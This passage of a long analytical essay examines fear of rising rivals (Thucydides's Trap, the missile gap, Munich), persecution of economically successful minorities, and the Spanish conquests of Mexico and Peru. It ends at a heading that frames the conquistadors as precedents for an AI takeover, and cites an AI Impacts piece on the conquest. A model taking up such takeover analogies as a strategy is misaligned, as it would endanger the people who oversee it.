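Their fear also depended on a forecast of Russia's strength. Nobody can know how strong Russia would have become in peacetime, because three years of war had helped bring down its monarchy by 1917. Even if Russia had grown as strong as German leaders expected, it would not necessarily have attacked Germany. They risked a war against at least two great powers rather than accept a worse position in the Balkans, which was arguably an overreaction even given what they knew.

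### Sixteen rivalries and twelve wars

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Graham Allison calls the danger of such wars "Thucydides's Trap". The Harvard project he led found 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and the rise of reunified Germany since the 1990s.

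Even if Allison's 16 cases were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true rate of war anywhere between about 48 and 93 percent, so they don't establish that a rising power brings a 75 percent chance of war. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, notes that Allison acknowledges the case file might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

The cases are also not a random sample. Researchers at New York University who tried to replicate the project found that it never defined "ruling power" and "rising power" in measurable terms. It relied on one reference work, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, to settle differences between historians. In a commentary, RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, asks why the file includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs but not Prussia's challenge to Austria. Adding Prussia would have raised the share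 of wars, since it fought Austria in 1866. But without a fixed rule for choosing cases, nobody can tell how many peaceful rises are missing. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, and Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, both object to this kind of selection bias.

Allison's file also has no comparison group. To show that shifts in power make war more likely, he would need to know how often great powers fought when their relative strength was stable. Great powers fought often in these centuries, and Levy agrees with Chan that many of their wars involved no power transition.

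Some of the classifications are doubtful too. The file presents the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, and lists Russia as a supporter of the ruling power. Yet it also describes Russia as a rising power that frightened Germany. Levy considers the German–Russian rivalry more important, because the naval race between Britain and Germany was largely over by 1911 or 1912. He also argues that struggles for control of a region work differently from struggles for world leadership, but Allison's totals count both together.

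According to the file itself, the rising power attacked first in at least five of the 12 wars, including those of Sweden in 1630, Japan in 1904 and Germany in 1939. A writer for China-US Focus fairly defends Allison on this point, since Allison claims only that war becomes more likely during a power shift, whoever starts it. But the total of 12 is therefore not a count of wars caused by fear of a rising rival. France's declaration of war on Prussia in 1870 is a clearer example of that fear leading to war. French leaders thought they could still win and wanted to fight before Prussia grew further, although Prussia's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had deliberately provoked them.

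Alliances may also explain part of the pattern. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the same 16 cases by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten rivalries with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. This fits 1914, when alliances spread a Balkan dispute across Europe. But with so few cases, a difference this large would appear about one time in eight even if alliances had no effect.

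The file is more useful for its individual histories than as a statistic. In one of them, a restriction helped bring on a war. In August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt stopped oil exports to Japan, which was trying to conquer China and imported almost all its oil. Japan would grow weaker as its stocks ran down, so its leaders had a reason to fight soon. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Dean Acheson, later US secretary of state, wrote that nobody in Washington had realised how much risk the Japanese government would accept, because it saw the conquest of Asia as a matter of its own survival.

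The United States had good reasons to oppose Japan's conquests, and its embargo was not the only cause of the war. But peaceful measures to slow a rival's growth, such as American export controls on advanced chips, can cause the sudden loss of power that tempts the rival to attack.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

In these cases leaders could see roughly how strong their rivals were. American officials had to guess at Soviet strength after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* cites an aide to President Dwight Eisenhower who recalled that the president had been expecting such a launch for years. The launch mattered to Eisenhower as evidence that the Soviet Union could attack with long-range missiles.

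The alarm was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968, records how the estimates changed. The count in the last row comes from a 1963 intelligence estimate that the State Department published.

| Date of estimate | What it covered | Number |
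|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | ICBMs the Soviets could have by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | Probable launchers in mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | Launchers then in operation | 10–25 |
| October 1963, looking back | Launchers ever deployed for the first-generation ICBM | 4 |

The February 1960 estimate was thus about 35 to 50 times too high. Public claims went further. According to Military Wiki, the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that by 1963 the Soviets would have as many as 1,500 missiles and the Americans 130.

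American intelligence was largely right about Soviet technology. Analysts had learned the missile's range and probable accuracy by monitoring test flights. But they wrongly assumed that because the Soviet Union could build many such missiles and had a strong strategic reason to do so, it would build them quickly. The CIA later concluded that in 1958 the Soviet government had decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome first models while it developed better ones.

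Soviet secrecy made the mistake hard to correct. The United States could monitor only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts reasoned, correctly, that failing to find missile bases did not prove there were none. As a result, a fruitless search did little to lower the estimate. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the alarm with talk of competition with the United States. His government had the motive Fearon describes for hiding a weakness, because a reputation for strength improves a state's bargaining position.

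In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who directed the estimates, wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that his office would rather have given no figures. It gave them because the threat was so important. The Air Force often argued for higher numbers than the CIA's director accepted, and the Army for lower ones.

Satellites helped to end the dispute. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful CORONA spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, and that a mission in late 1961 proved that no missiles filled the unexplored parts of Siberia. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) already drew on the first positive identification of deployment sites.

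The missile gap was a false alarm, but the whole American response was not clearly an overreaction. In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", though it is judging its own work. The estimators were right that the Soviet force would grow, and by October 1963 it had between 105 and 120 operational launchers. Protecting American missiles in hardened sites was therefore useful even though the danger came later than expected. Better satellites would have been worth having whether or not they confirmed the gap. But attacking the Soviet Union to forestall its supposed lead would have been a catastrophic response to a handful of missiles.

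### When Britain gave way to the United States

Governments that fear a rising rival can also try to satisfy it. Powell points out that when both sides know each other's strength and a concession does not change that strength, a state is always better off conceding than fighting, however large the demand. Two British decisions, about forty years apart, show how much this depends on those conditions.

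By the 1890s the American economy was larger than Britain's, and the United States was demanding a say in disputes between European and Latin American countries. One such dispute, over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, caused a war scare in late 1895. In January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that a war with America in the near future had become more than a possibility.

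British leaders understood the case for preventive action, but thought they had missed their chance. The Belfer Center's file quotes Salisbury regretting that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War to weaken the United States. "Two such chances are not given to a nation," he wrote. In 1901 the head of the Admiralty warned that the Americans could afford to build a larger navy than Britain's. His senior naval adviser said in 1904 that Britain would certainly lose a war against the United States, so preparing for one was a waste of time.

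Britain therefore gave in to American demands over territory in Canada and Latin America, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. By the end of 1903 it had accepted American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere and received nothing in return. The Royal Navy also stopped counting the American fleet when applying its rule that Britain should have as many battleships as the next two largest fleets combined.

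The accommodation held, and American loans and supplies later helped Britain win the First World War. Weakness partly explains Britain's accommodation. Britain had little chance of winning a war in the Americas, faced more pressing threats closer to home and could find no ally in the region against the United States. But a weak state can still face one demand after another, and Britain's concessions gave the United States little new power to threaten Britain itself.

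Other scholars, who support power transition theory, argue that the United States was content with the international order Britain had built. Their theory holds that rising states fight when they are dissatisfied with the existing order. Levy finds this argument plausible but notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure satisfaction, and without an independent measure it is easy to call a rising state satisfied simply because it did not fight.

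### Why accommodation failed at Munich

In September 1938 Britain and France let Germany annex the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Germany was rearming quickly. It built 368 military aircraft in 1933 and 5,235 in 1938, more than Britain and France combined. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed Adolf Hitler wanted to undo the injustices of the 1919 peace treaty and could be satisfied with a limited concession.

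At the time, it was uncertain how far Hitler meant to expand. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that taking in Austria and the Sudeten Germans might, but need not, be the first step in a German expansion eastward. Winston Churchill and others had warned of worse. In March 1939 Hitler occupied most of what remained of Czechoslovakia, which he could not present as the recovery of German-speaking areas. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Chamberlain that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the East.

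Powell argues that war came because the British, as they learned more about Hitler, became more certain that his demands exceeded anything they were willing to concede. Better information about him would therefore not have produced a deal.

The concession was also dangerous because it handed over a source of military power. Fearon describes a commitment problem that arises when states bargain over such sources, and Powell gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 as an example. The Sudetenland contained many of the country's border fortifications. Once Germany held them, the rest of Czechoslovakia was much harder to defend, and the only assurance against further demands was Hitler's word.

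### Which concessions lasted

Two other cases in Allison's file help distinguish British policy around 1900 from British policy in 1938. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Portugal and Spain divided the lands outside Europe between them. After 1990, Britain and France accepted a reunified Germany despite their leaders' private fears.

| Concession | What the rising power gained | Did it make further demands harder to refuse? | What restrained the rising power | Result |
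|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal to Spain, 1494 | Most of the Americas | Not much, as Portugal kept the route to India | Fear of excommunication, memory of a costly war | Held |
| Britain to the United States, 1895–1903 | Supremacy in the Western Hemisphere | Not in Britain's own region | Its limited aims | Held |
| Britain and France to Germany, 1938 | The Sudetenland | Yes | Hitler's word | Failed within six months |
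| Britain and France to Germany, after 1990 | Unity and economic leadership | Not by military means | European institutions, a small army, the American presence | Has held |

The concessions that lasted did little to help the rising power take something its rival considered vital. The 1938 concession, by contrast, weakened the defence against the next demand. Size seems to have mattered less, since the concession that gave Spain most of two continents lasted.

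The commitment problem was also less severe in two of the cases that held. The Portuguese and Spanish kings both needed the Church's approval to rule as Catholic monarchs, so the pope could act as a rough substitute for a court. Germany after 1990 chose not to build an army to match its economy and tied itself to European institutions, while the United States continued to guarantee security in the region. In Fearon's model, a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength in this way if its rivals then have less reason to attack. The United States around 1900 accepted no comparable limit, and Britain had to hope that American aims would stay modest.

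Four cases with known outcomes cannot show which of these conditions matters most, but some are easier for governments to judge in advance. In September 1938, Hitler's aims were difficult to establish, but governments could see from a map that Czechoslovakia would be much harder to defend without its border fortifications.

Refusing a dangerous concession does not guarantee a better result. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for small islands that he thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. According to Fearon, both sides clearly wanted to avoid the war that followed. Finland lost the war and gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but it remained independent. The Baltic states, which had let Soviet troops in, lost their independence within a year.

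## Persecution and exclusion of economically successful minorities

A minority that succeeds in trade or lending usually has no army or state of its own, so a majority can attack or expel it at little risk. A *middleman minority* is an ethnic minority concentrated in occupations that link other groups, such as trade and moneylending. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) lists the Chinese in Indonesia, the Lebanese in Sierra Leone and the Armenians in the Ottoman Empire among those that have been persecuted.

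Economically successful minorities are often stereotyped as competent but cold, which attracts envy. Cuddy and colleagues expected people to cooperate with an envied group in calm times and attack it in a crisis. Grosfeld and colleagues could test this with records of when and where mobs attacked Jews in the Russian Empire over 128 years.

### When pogroms broke out in the Russian Empire

A pogrom was a mob attack on Jews that usually combined assault, murder and looting. The one in Odessa in October 1905 killed between 300 and 1,000 people. Grosfeld and colleagues studied the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire, to which the government confined most Jews. In 1897 Jews were 11 percent of the population there, but 92 percent of the grain traders and 37 percent of the moneylenders, in large part because the law barred them from farming or owning farmland in most of the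 Pale.

The researchers divided the Pale into 576 squares, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and recorded whether a pogrom took place in each square in each year from 1800 to 1927. They counted 638 pogroms, the vast majority in three waves: 1881–1882, 1903–1906 and 1917–1921. They identified bad harvests from temperatures that climatologists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and archives, and checked these temperatures against grain yields, prices and famine relief. They counted a year as politically turbulent if there was a violent succession, a lost war, an invasion, a general strike or a revolution in that year or the year before. Their estimates allow for lasting differences between places and for anything that affected the whole Pale in a given year.

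In an average year, a map square in the Russian Empire had a 0.5 percent chance of a pogrom. During political turmoil, a local crop failure raised that chance by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices raised it by 3.8 points. Neither had such an effect in politically calm years. The famine of 1891, the empire's largest, did not set off a wave of pogroms, and neither did Napoleon's invasion or the Crimean War.

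Even when all the shocks came together, the estimated chance of a pogrom depended on the share of moneylenders and grain traders who were Jewish. It ranged from zero where Jews had the smallest share of both occupations to 12.5 percent where every moneylender and grain trader was Jewish.

### Why scapegoating is not enough

Grosfeld and colleagues found no extra violence in places where Jews dominated trade in goods other than grain, although they had no evidence that these traders were poorer than grain traders and lenders. This does not fit well with the common explanation that people blamed Jews for whatever went wrong, since mobs would then have attacked Jews regardless of occupation. The wish to plunder a rich elite does not explain the pattern well either, because most Jews in the Pale were poor. A breakdown of policing is also a
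 poor explanation, at least before 1917, because the state could still punish rioters during the first two waves and often did.

Their own explanation starts from the way credit worked. Lenders often postponed or forgave a peasant's debt after a failed harvest because they expected to do business with him for years. Suppose that a lender earns 1 a year from a peasant for as long as their relationship lasts. After a bad harvest, he could recover 4 at once by calling in the debt, but this would end the relationship. If the relationship has a probability *q* of surviving each year, the expected value of forgiving the debt is

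*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = *q* / (1 − *q*).

When *q* is 0.9, forgiving the debt is worth 9 to the lender, so he forgives it. When *q* is 0.7, forgiving it is worth only about 2.3, so he demands payment. The harvest is equally bad in both cases, and his decision differs only because the future is less certain.

Political turmoil created that uncertainty. In March 1881 revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II, who had freed the serfs, and peasants feared that his successor would make them serfs again. A peasant who might become a serf could not credibly promise to keep doing business with his lender, a commitment problem like the one between rival states. Lenders therefore wanted their money at once, but the harvest had left peasants unable to pay. Peasants attacked the lenders because they expected this demand. Grain traders, who also sold on credit, were in the same position when prices rose.

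The results would be misleading if Jews had become lenders mainly where their neighbours were already most hostile. To check this, Grosfeld and colleagues mapped earlier anti-Jewish violence and the eighteenth-century publication of antisemitic books. Once they allowed for the general separation of Jews and non-Jews into different jobs, neither measure was related to the share of Jews in lending or grain trading. Comparing neighbouring squares gave similar results.

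The credit explanation is less certain than the pattern of violence. The data cover harvests, occupations and pogroms, but not individual loans, and most of the occupational figures come from a census taken after the first wave. A narrower form of scapegoating could produce the same pattern, if hungry people blamed whoever sold them grain and collected their debts. Blame certainly played some part. In 1881 a rumour spread that Jews had killed the tsar, and in the second wave monarchist groups known as the Black Hundreds accused Jews of causing the revolution. The researchers' own VoxEU column, *Political and economic drivers of pogroms*, calls widespread antisemitism a prerequisite for the violence.

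Cuddy and colleagues' hypothesis therefore holds only in part. Cooperation did turn into attack during crises, but mainly where a minority controlled people's food or debts. General success in business was not enough. The government then made the problem worse with its May Laws of 1882, which barred Jews from moving to the countryside and from owning or renting land there. This kept them in the occupations that exposed them to attack.

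### Excluding Chinese workers from the United States

In 1882 the US Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country and Chinese residents from becoming citizens. Chinese immigrants were then about 12 percent of working-age men in the western states, and white workers accused them of taking jobs. Senator John F. Miller, an early supporter of exclusion, called the Chinese "a degraded and inferior race" in an 1881 Senate speech. Many employers opposed the law because they considered Chinese workers highly productive and hard to replace.

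Supporters thus looked down on the Chinese while fearing their competition. They saw a realistic threat to jobs and a symbolic threat to what Miller called Anglo-Saxon civilisation. Their fear only partly fits the idea of fear of superiority, because white workers could worry about losing jobs to people they considered less able than themselves.

The Chinese were excluded before other immigrants partly because their government was too weak to resist. Hoi (2023), in *The Hinge of the Golden Door*, notes that there was also strong pressure to exclude the Japanese and Catholic Europeans, but other countries would have treated such a law as a hostile act. President Rutherford B. Hayes had vetoed an earlier bill because a treaty with China guaranteed free migration, and in 1880 the United States pressed China into renegotiating the treaty.

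In *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act*, Long, Medici and colleagues (2024) asked whether white workers gained from the law. They compared counties in eight western states from 1850 to 1940, separating those where the Chinese share of the population in 1880 was above the median of 4 percent from the rest. They controlled for railways, mines and statewide changes.

| Outcome after 1882 | Estimated effect in counties with many Chinese residents |
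|---|---|
| Chinese male workers | −64% |
| White male workers | −28% |
| Skilled white workers | −32% |
| Typical income of white workers' occupations | −4% |
| Manufacturing output | −62% |
| Number of manufacturing establishments | −54% to −69%, depending on the method |

These figures measure slower growth rather than decline. Between 1880 and 1940, the average white population of the counties studied rose from 4,126 to 39,141, and manufacturing output rose almost twentyfold. Counties that had relied on Chinese workers grew much less than the others, and the gap persisted until 1940.

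Most of the missing white workers were men from the eastern states or abroad who never came. The law had no clear effect on the number of white workers born in the West, except that more of them became miners. These miners were the only group of white men that Long and colleagues found to have gained. Counties where more of the Chinese workers had been skilled also lost more skilled white workers, which suggests that the two groups had made each other more productive. Chinese contractors had supplied whole teams of men, along with their food and housing, so employers lost this service as well as the workers.

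Counties with many Chinese residents might have fallen behind even without exclusion. To test this, Long and colleagues identified eastern and midwestern counties that had almost no Chinese residents but shared the features that had attracted Chinese settlers in the West. Those counties generally grew faster than others after 1882. The researchers also found no sign that workers or factories had moved to neighbouring counties.

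### How large was the damage?

At a conference in October 2024, James Feigenbaum raised several objections to the study. Western counties are huge, so comparing towns might match similar places better. The income scores are known to be unreliable for farmers. Migrants who avoided the affected counties may have settled elsewhere, not necessarily in a neighboring county, in which case the country lost less than the counties did. Sparsely settled counties also probably had no workers in many industries. Long and colleagues added one to each count before taking logarithms to keep these zeros in the data, but percentages calculated this way can depend heavily on the method. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

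Hoi's study followed individual men instead of places, linking census records for more than two million men born in the United States. It compared those who lived in areas with many Chinese workers in 1880 with similar men elsewhere. By 1900 the men from the affected areas were in occupations with 6 to 15 percent lower average income. But men who first started work there within about three or four years of the ban were in better-paid occupations in 1900 than men who had started elsewhere at the same time. Those who started over the following decade were consistently worse off. Hoi argues that higher wages for unskilled work discouraged men from learning better-paid trades, and that other immigrants later arrived and removed the advantage.

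Hoi found no significant loss of population or industrial output, which contradicts Long and colleagues. His study ends in 1900, but that cannot fully explain the difference, since Long and colleagues' estimates turn negative soon after 1882. Whether the ban greatly slowed the growth of the West remains uncertain. But neither study found a lasting benefit for the average white worker, though such a benefit was the main economic argument for the law.

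One reason may be that supporters had misjudged the competition. An essay on Bunk, a history website, cites 1963 research by the historian Ping Chiu, who found that Chinese and white workers in California mostly did different jobs. Efficient factories in the East hurt California's white workers more than Chinese competition did.

Employers can also respond to a labour shortage without paying more. Ran Abramitzky, who discussed the study at the same event, considered its account of the mechanism only suggestive and pointed to two later restrictions on immigration. When the United States limited European immigration in the 1920s, employers in the cities hired Mexicans and Americans from other areas, and farmers bought machines. At the end of 1964, the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in about half a million Mexican farm workers a year. Domestic farm workers' wages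 hardly changed, and farmers again turned to machines.

The Exclusion Act was probably an overreaction even by its supporters' own standard, leaving aside the harm it did to the Chinese. Employers, who had an interest in keeping Chinese workers, had warned that they would be hard to replace. The Act also shows that an expiry date does not make a restriction temporary if legislators are unwilling to let it expire. It was supposed to last ten years, but Congress renewed it in 1892, made it indefinite in 1902 and repealed it in 1943, when China was a wartime ally.

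### The dismissal of Jewish scientists in Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. The regime selected Jews by ancestry, so a clerk could lose his post as easily as a famous physicist. It also persecuted Roma and disabled people, whom it considered inferior. Resentment of Jewish success helped Nazi propaganda, but fear of superior ability cannot explain whom the regime persecuted.

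The dismissals measurably reduced German scientific output. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effect of losing scientists with the effect of Allied bombing of university buildings. A department that lost 10 percent of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run, and the decline persisted. Losing 10 percent of its physical facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

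Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, found that large firms that lost senior Jewish managers had persistently lower share prices, dividends and returns. Removing this small number of people reduced the firms' combined market value by an amount equal to about 1.8 percent of German national product, though this was a loss of wealth rather than of yearly output.

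Some of the scientists Germany drove out went to the United States, a future enemy. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patenting by American inventors in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, partly because the émigrés attracted new researchers to those fields.

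### The expulsion of Asians from Uganda

In August 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, ordered the country's Asians to leave. Van Hear (2012) estimates in *Four decades after the expulsion of Ugandan Asians* that about 60,000 people of South Asian descent lived there, and that around half of them had British passports. According to Good Authority, a political science website, nearly 20,000 of those expelled were Ugandan citizens, whom the decree left stateless. Those expelled could take $120 and 485 pounds of belongings.

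Van Hear regards Uganda's expulsion of its Asian minority as an attempt to divert attention from the country's troubles to a scapegoat. Mamdani (1993), who was among those expelled, objects in *The Ugandan Asian Expulsion* to explanations based mainly on race. He traces the conflict to earlier colonial and postcolonial policies meant to transfer business to Africans. The expulsion also gave the government a great deal of property to distribute. The Ugandan magazine *The Independent* reports that Asians had left behind 5,655 farms, ranches and estates by the end of 1972.

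Uganda's economy grew by 6.4 percent in 1971, shrank by 1.1 percent in 1972 and 3.0 percent in 1973, and grew by 1.6 percent in 1974, according to World Bank figures reproduced by the United Nations University. By the time Amin fled in 1979, national output was about a fifth below its 1970 level. Much of the decline therefore came years after the expulsion, and Daily Monitor's *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin* rightly warns against attributing all of it to the Asians' departure. Hundreds of American and British teachers and civil servants also left during the 1970s, and Uganda faced an economic boycott.

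New Vision's *Amin’s ecomomic war left Uganda on crutches* reports that sugar production fell by 83 percent between 1971 and 1976, from 145,000 tonnes to 24,650, while coffee production fell by 22 percent. Amin's misrule affected both industries, but Asian-owned estates and mills had produced most of the sugar, while African smallholders grew most of the coffee. The much larger fall in sugar suggests that losing the owners and managers did serious harm beyond that caused by the misrule, although a mill also needs spare parts and fuel that a coffee farmer can do without.

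### Redistribution without expulsion in Malaysia

Malaysia faced similar resentment at about the same time. The Chinese were roughly a third of its people and owned far more of its businesses than the Malay majority. In May 1969, riots between the two communities killed almost 200 people by the official count, most of them Chinese. In 1971 the government introduced the New Economic Policy, which aimed to reduce poverty among all groups and end the link between ethnicity and occupation.

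Belief in a minority's superior ability was more explicit in Malaysia than in the other cases. In *The Malay Dilemma* (1970), Mahathir Mohamad, later prime minister, argued that heredity and environment had left Malays unable to compete with the Chinese on equal terms, and that Malays needed protection. Government policy gave Malays and other indigenous groups preference in university places, government jobs, licences and share offers, and set a target for them to own 30 percent of company shares by 1990. The Chinese still kept their citizenship, property and votes, and a Chinese party remained in the governing coalition.

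Official figures show a large change in who owned Malaysian companies.

| Owners | Share in 1970 | Share in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Malays and other indigenous groups | about 2% | about 19% |
| Chinese Malaysians | about 27% | about 45% |
| Foreigners | about 63% | about 25% |

The indigenous share of ownership rose without the Chinese share falling, because foreign owners' share shrank and the economy grew by more than 6 percent a year. Critics dispute the figures, partly because the government valued stock at face value instead of market price. Poverty in peninsular Malaysia also fell, from about half of households to about 15 percent. Malaysia had oil, valuable exports and a far more stable government than Uganda, so the policy alone does not explain these results.

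The preferences also shut qualified Chinese and Indian students out of some universities, and many educated members of both minorities emigrated. The policy was due to end in 1990, but later governments continued many of its preferences.

### What drove restriction and what made coexistence last

Malaysia's government acted more openly than the others on a belief that a minority was better at business, and its policy was the mildest. One case isn't enough to show that such a belief makes policy milder, but something else must explain the harsher cases. Rioters in the Pale wanted relief from debts and grain prices, and American workers wanted fewer competitors. The Nazis acted on a racial doctrine, and Amin gained property to distribute. A minority's success mattered mainly because it gave the group something that others wanted or depended on.

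The minorities suffered most, losing lives, homes and citizenship. Many people in the majority also lost, often without knowing it. A labourer in Ohio, for example, could not tell that he would have found a better job in California if the Chinese had stayed. The people who gained were fewer and easier to identify. They included western-born miners in the United States and, as Daily Monitor's *Aftermath of the Asian expulsion on Uganda’s economy* describes, the soldiers and businesspeople who received Asian property in Uganda. A restriction can therefore stay popular long after it has failed at its stated purpose.

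In a 2013 study, the economist Saumitra Jha found that Hindus and Muslims had coexisted for centuries in South Asian towns that were once medieval trading ports. Muslim merchants in the ports had links to trade and pilgrimage routes across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could neither copy nor seize, and each community needed what the other supplied. Local organisations grew up to support this trade and share its gains. Between 1850 and 1950 the former ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other towns, even though their populations were more mixed and Europeans had broken the Muslim merchants' dominance two centuries earlier. Between 1950 and 1995 they were still half as prone.

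Jews in the Pale also did work that their neighbours needed, so complementary roles cannot be the whole explanation. Grosfeld and colleagues suggest that lending and dealing in food are different because a crisis can suddenly put the minority's interests in conflict with its neighbours'. A minority also loses protection when others learn to do its work. Grosfeld and colleagues cite research finding that the Reformation led to anti-Jewish violence in Protestant areas of Germany, where Protestants had entered moneylending, but not in Catholic areas.

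Being useful did not protect people from a government willing to lose what they contributed. German physics needed the scientists whom the Nazis dismissed, and Uganda needed its sugar mills. In both countries the state itself carried out the attack, and the victims had no court or ally within it that could stop the attack. The Chinese in Malaysia had some political protection because the governing coalition needed their votes as well as their businesses.

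## Societies that met stronger outsiders

Unlike the minorities that states expelled, some outsiders were strong enough to conquer the societies they met. Some of those societies lost their independence, their land and most of their people. In these cases, the people who distrusted the newcomers were right, which counts against the claim that fear of a more capable party usually does more harm than good.

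The newcomers' advantage was military and organisational. They had steel weapons, oceangoing ships, and governments and merchants who could keep sending men. They were not innately more intelligent than the people they attacked, who used the same equipment well once they had it. Inca nobles rode captured horses into battle within a few years of the Spanish invasion, and in the 1840s Māori with muskets built earthworks that withstood British artillery.

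### How a few hundred Spaniards defeated two empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Mexica, now usually called Aztecs, dominated several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of about 200,000. Their emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés in as a guest, and Cortés took him hostage. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, but Cortés returned, besieged the city and took it in August 1521.

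Most of Cortés's army at the final assault on Tenochtitlan was native. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote about the conquest in 2020 for the research group AI Impacts, counts about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that native people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

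Steel swords and armour let small groups of Spaniards survive against much larger ones, and horses were hard to stop on open ground. Guns were few and slow to load. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, 13 Spanish boats helped cut off the city's supplies. But the Spaniards already had swords, armour, horses and guns in 1520, when the Mexica beat them.

Smallpox arrived in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition, sent to arrest Cortés for acting without permission. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, who had ruled for less than three months. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, and the surviving defenders still held out for months.

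Disease played a larger part in Peru, where Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had already killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro met the winner, Atahualpa, under a promise of peace, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. Pizarro later killed him and marched on the capital, Cuzco, with help from the losing side in the civil war and from peoples the Incas had conquered.

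The Incas were slow to learn how to fight the invaders. In 1536 the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, mostly in mountain passes where horses were of little use, but they could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca refuge fell in 1572.

SuperSummary, a study guide to Restall's book, reports that he puts epidemic disease first among five causes of the Spanish victories and also stresses disunity among native peoples. In Peru, the epidemic contributed to that disunity by leaving the succession open.

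### What Tlaxcala gained and lost

Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a confederation of four small states that had resisted the Mexica for decades. Ocon's *La República de Los Indios* describes how its council divided over the Spaniards. Maxixcatzin, one of the four rulers, wanted an alliance, while the younger Xicotencatl, another ruler's son, wanted to fight. The council agreed to offer friendship but attack anyway, and to blame other groups if the attack failed.

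Tlaxcala's resistance to Cortés failed, and the Tlaxcalans asked for peace. In a letter excerpted in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief*, Cortés told his king that they had never had a master and had done all they could to avoid one. They then supplied Cortés with 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers.

Tlaxcala was in its strongest position in the summer of 1520, when the beaten Spaniards came to it for shelter. According to Ocon, the Mexica offered Tlaxcala a quarter of their territory if it would destroy the Spaniards. Xicotencatl wanted to accept, but the council refused. Its refusal was understandable, because the Mexica had recently starved Tlaxcala with a blockade and might not have kept their word either. But siding with the Spaniards created a commitment problem, because once Tenochtitlan fell, they no longer depended on Tlaxcala for survival, and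 no other power in the region could help it hold them to their promises. Cortés had Xicotencatl executed in 1521, although accounts differ on what he had done.

In 1535 the Spanish king pledged Tlaxcala's autonomy, and later decrees excused its people from tribute and from forced labour outside the province. Gibson, in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, found that officials never carried out the most valuable of these promises. Tlaxcalans paid tribute every year from 1521 and helped to build the cathedral in Puebla. Many of the other privileges were only honours.

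The alliance still gave Tlaxcala some time. Around 1550, by Gibson's account, Tlaxcala had a vigorous council run by its own nobles, and few Spaniards lived in the province. By the end of the century, epidemics had greatly reduced the native population and the number of settlers had grown. Officials granted Tlaxcalan land to Spaniards despite royal decrees against it, and cattle trampled the crops. Council members went to prison because the council could not pay its tribute.

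Tlaxcala did better than some other peoples. The Purhépecha, who ruled an empire to the west, surrendered without fighting and received similar terms. In 1530 the conquistador Nuño de Guzmán attacked them anyway, complaining that they had not handed over enough gold, and Tlaxcalan soldiers marched with him. Tlaxcala could remind the crown of its record of service, and the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* notes that it did so for centuries. Tlaxcala is now a separate Mexican state.

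### Conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover

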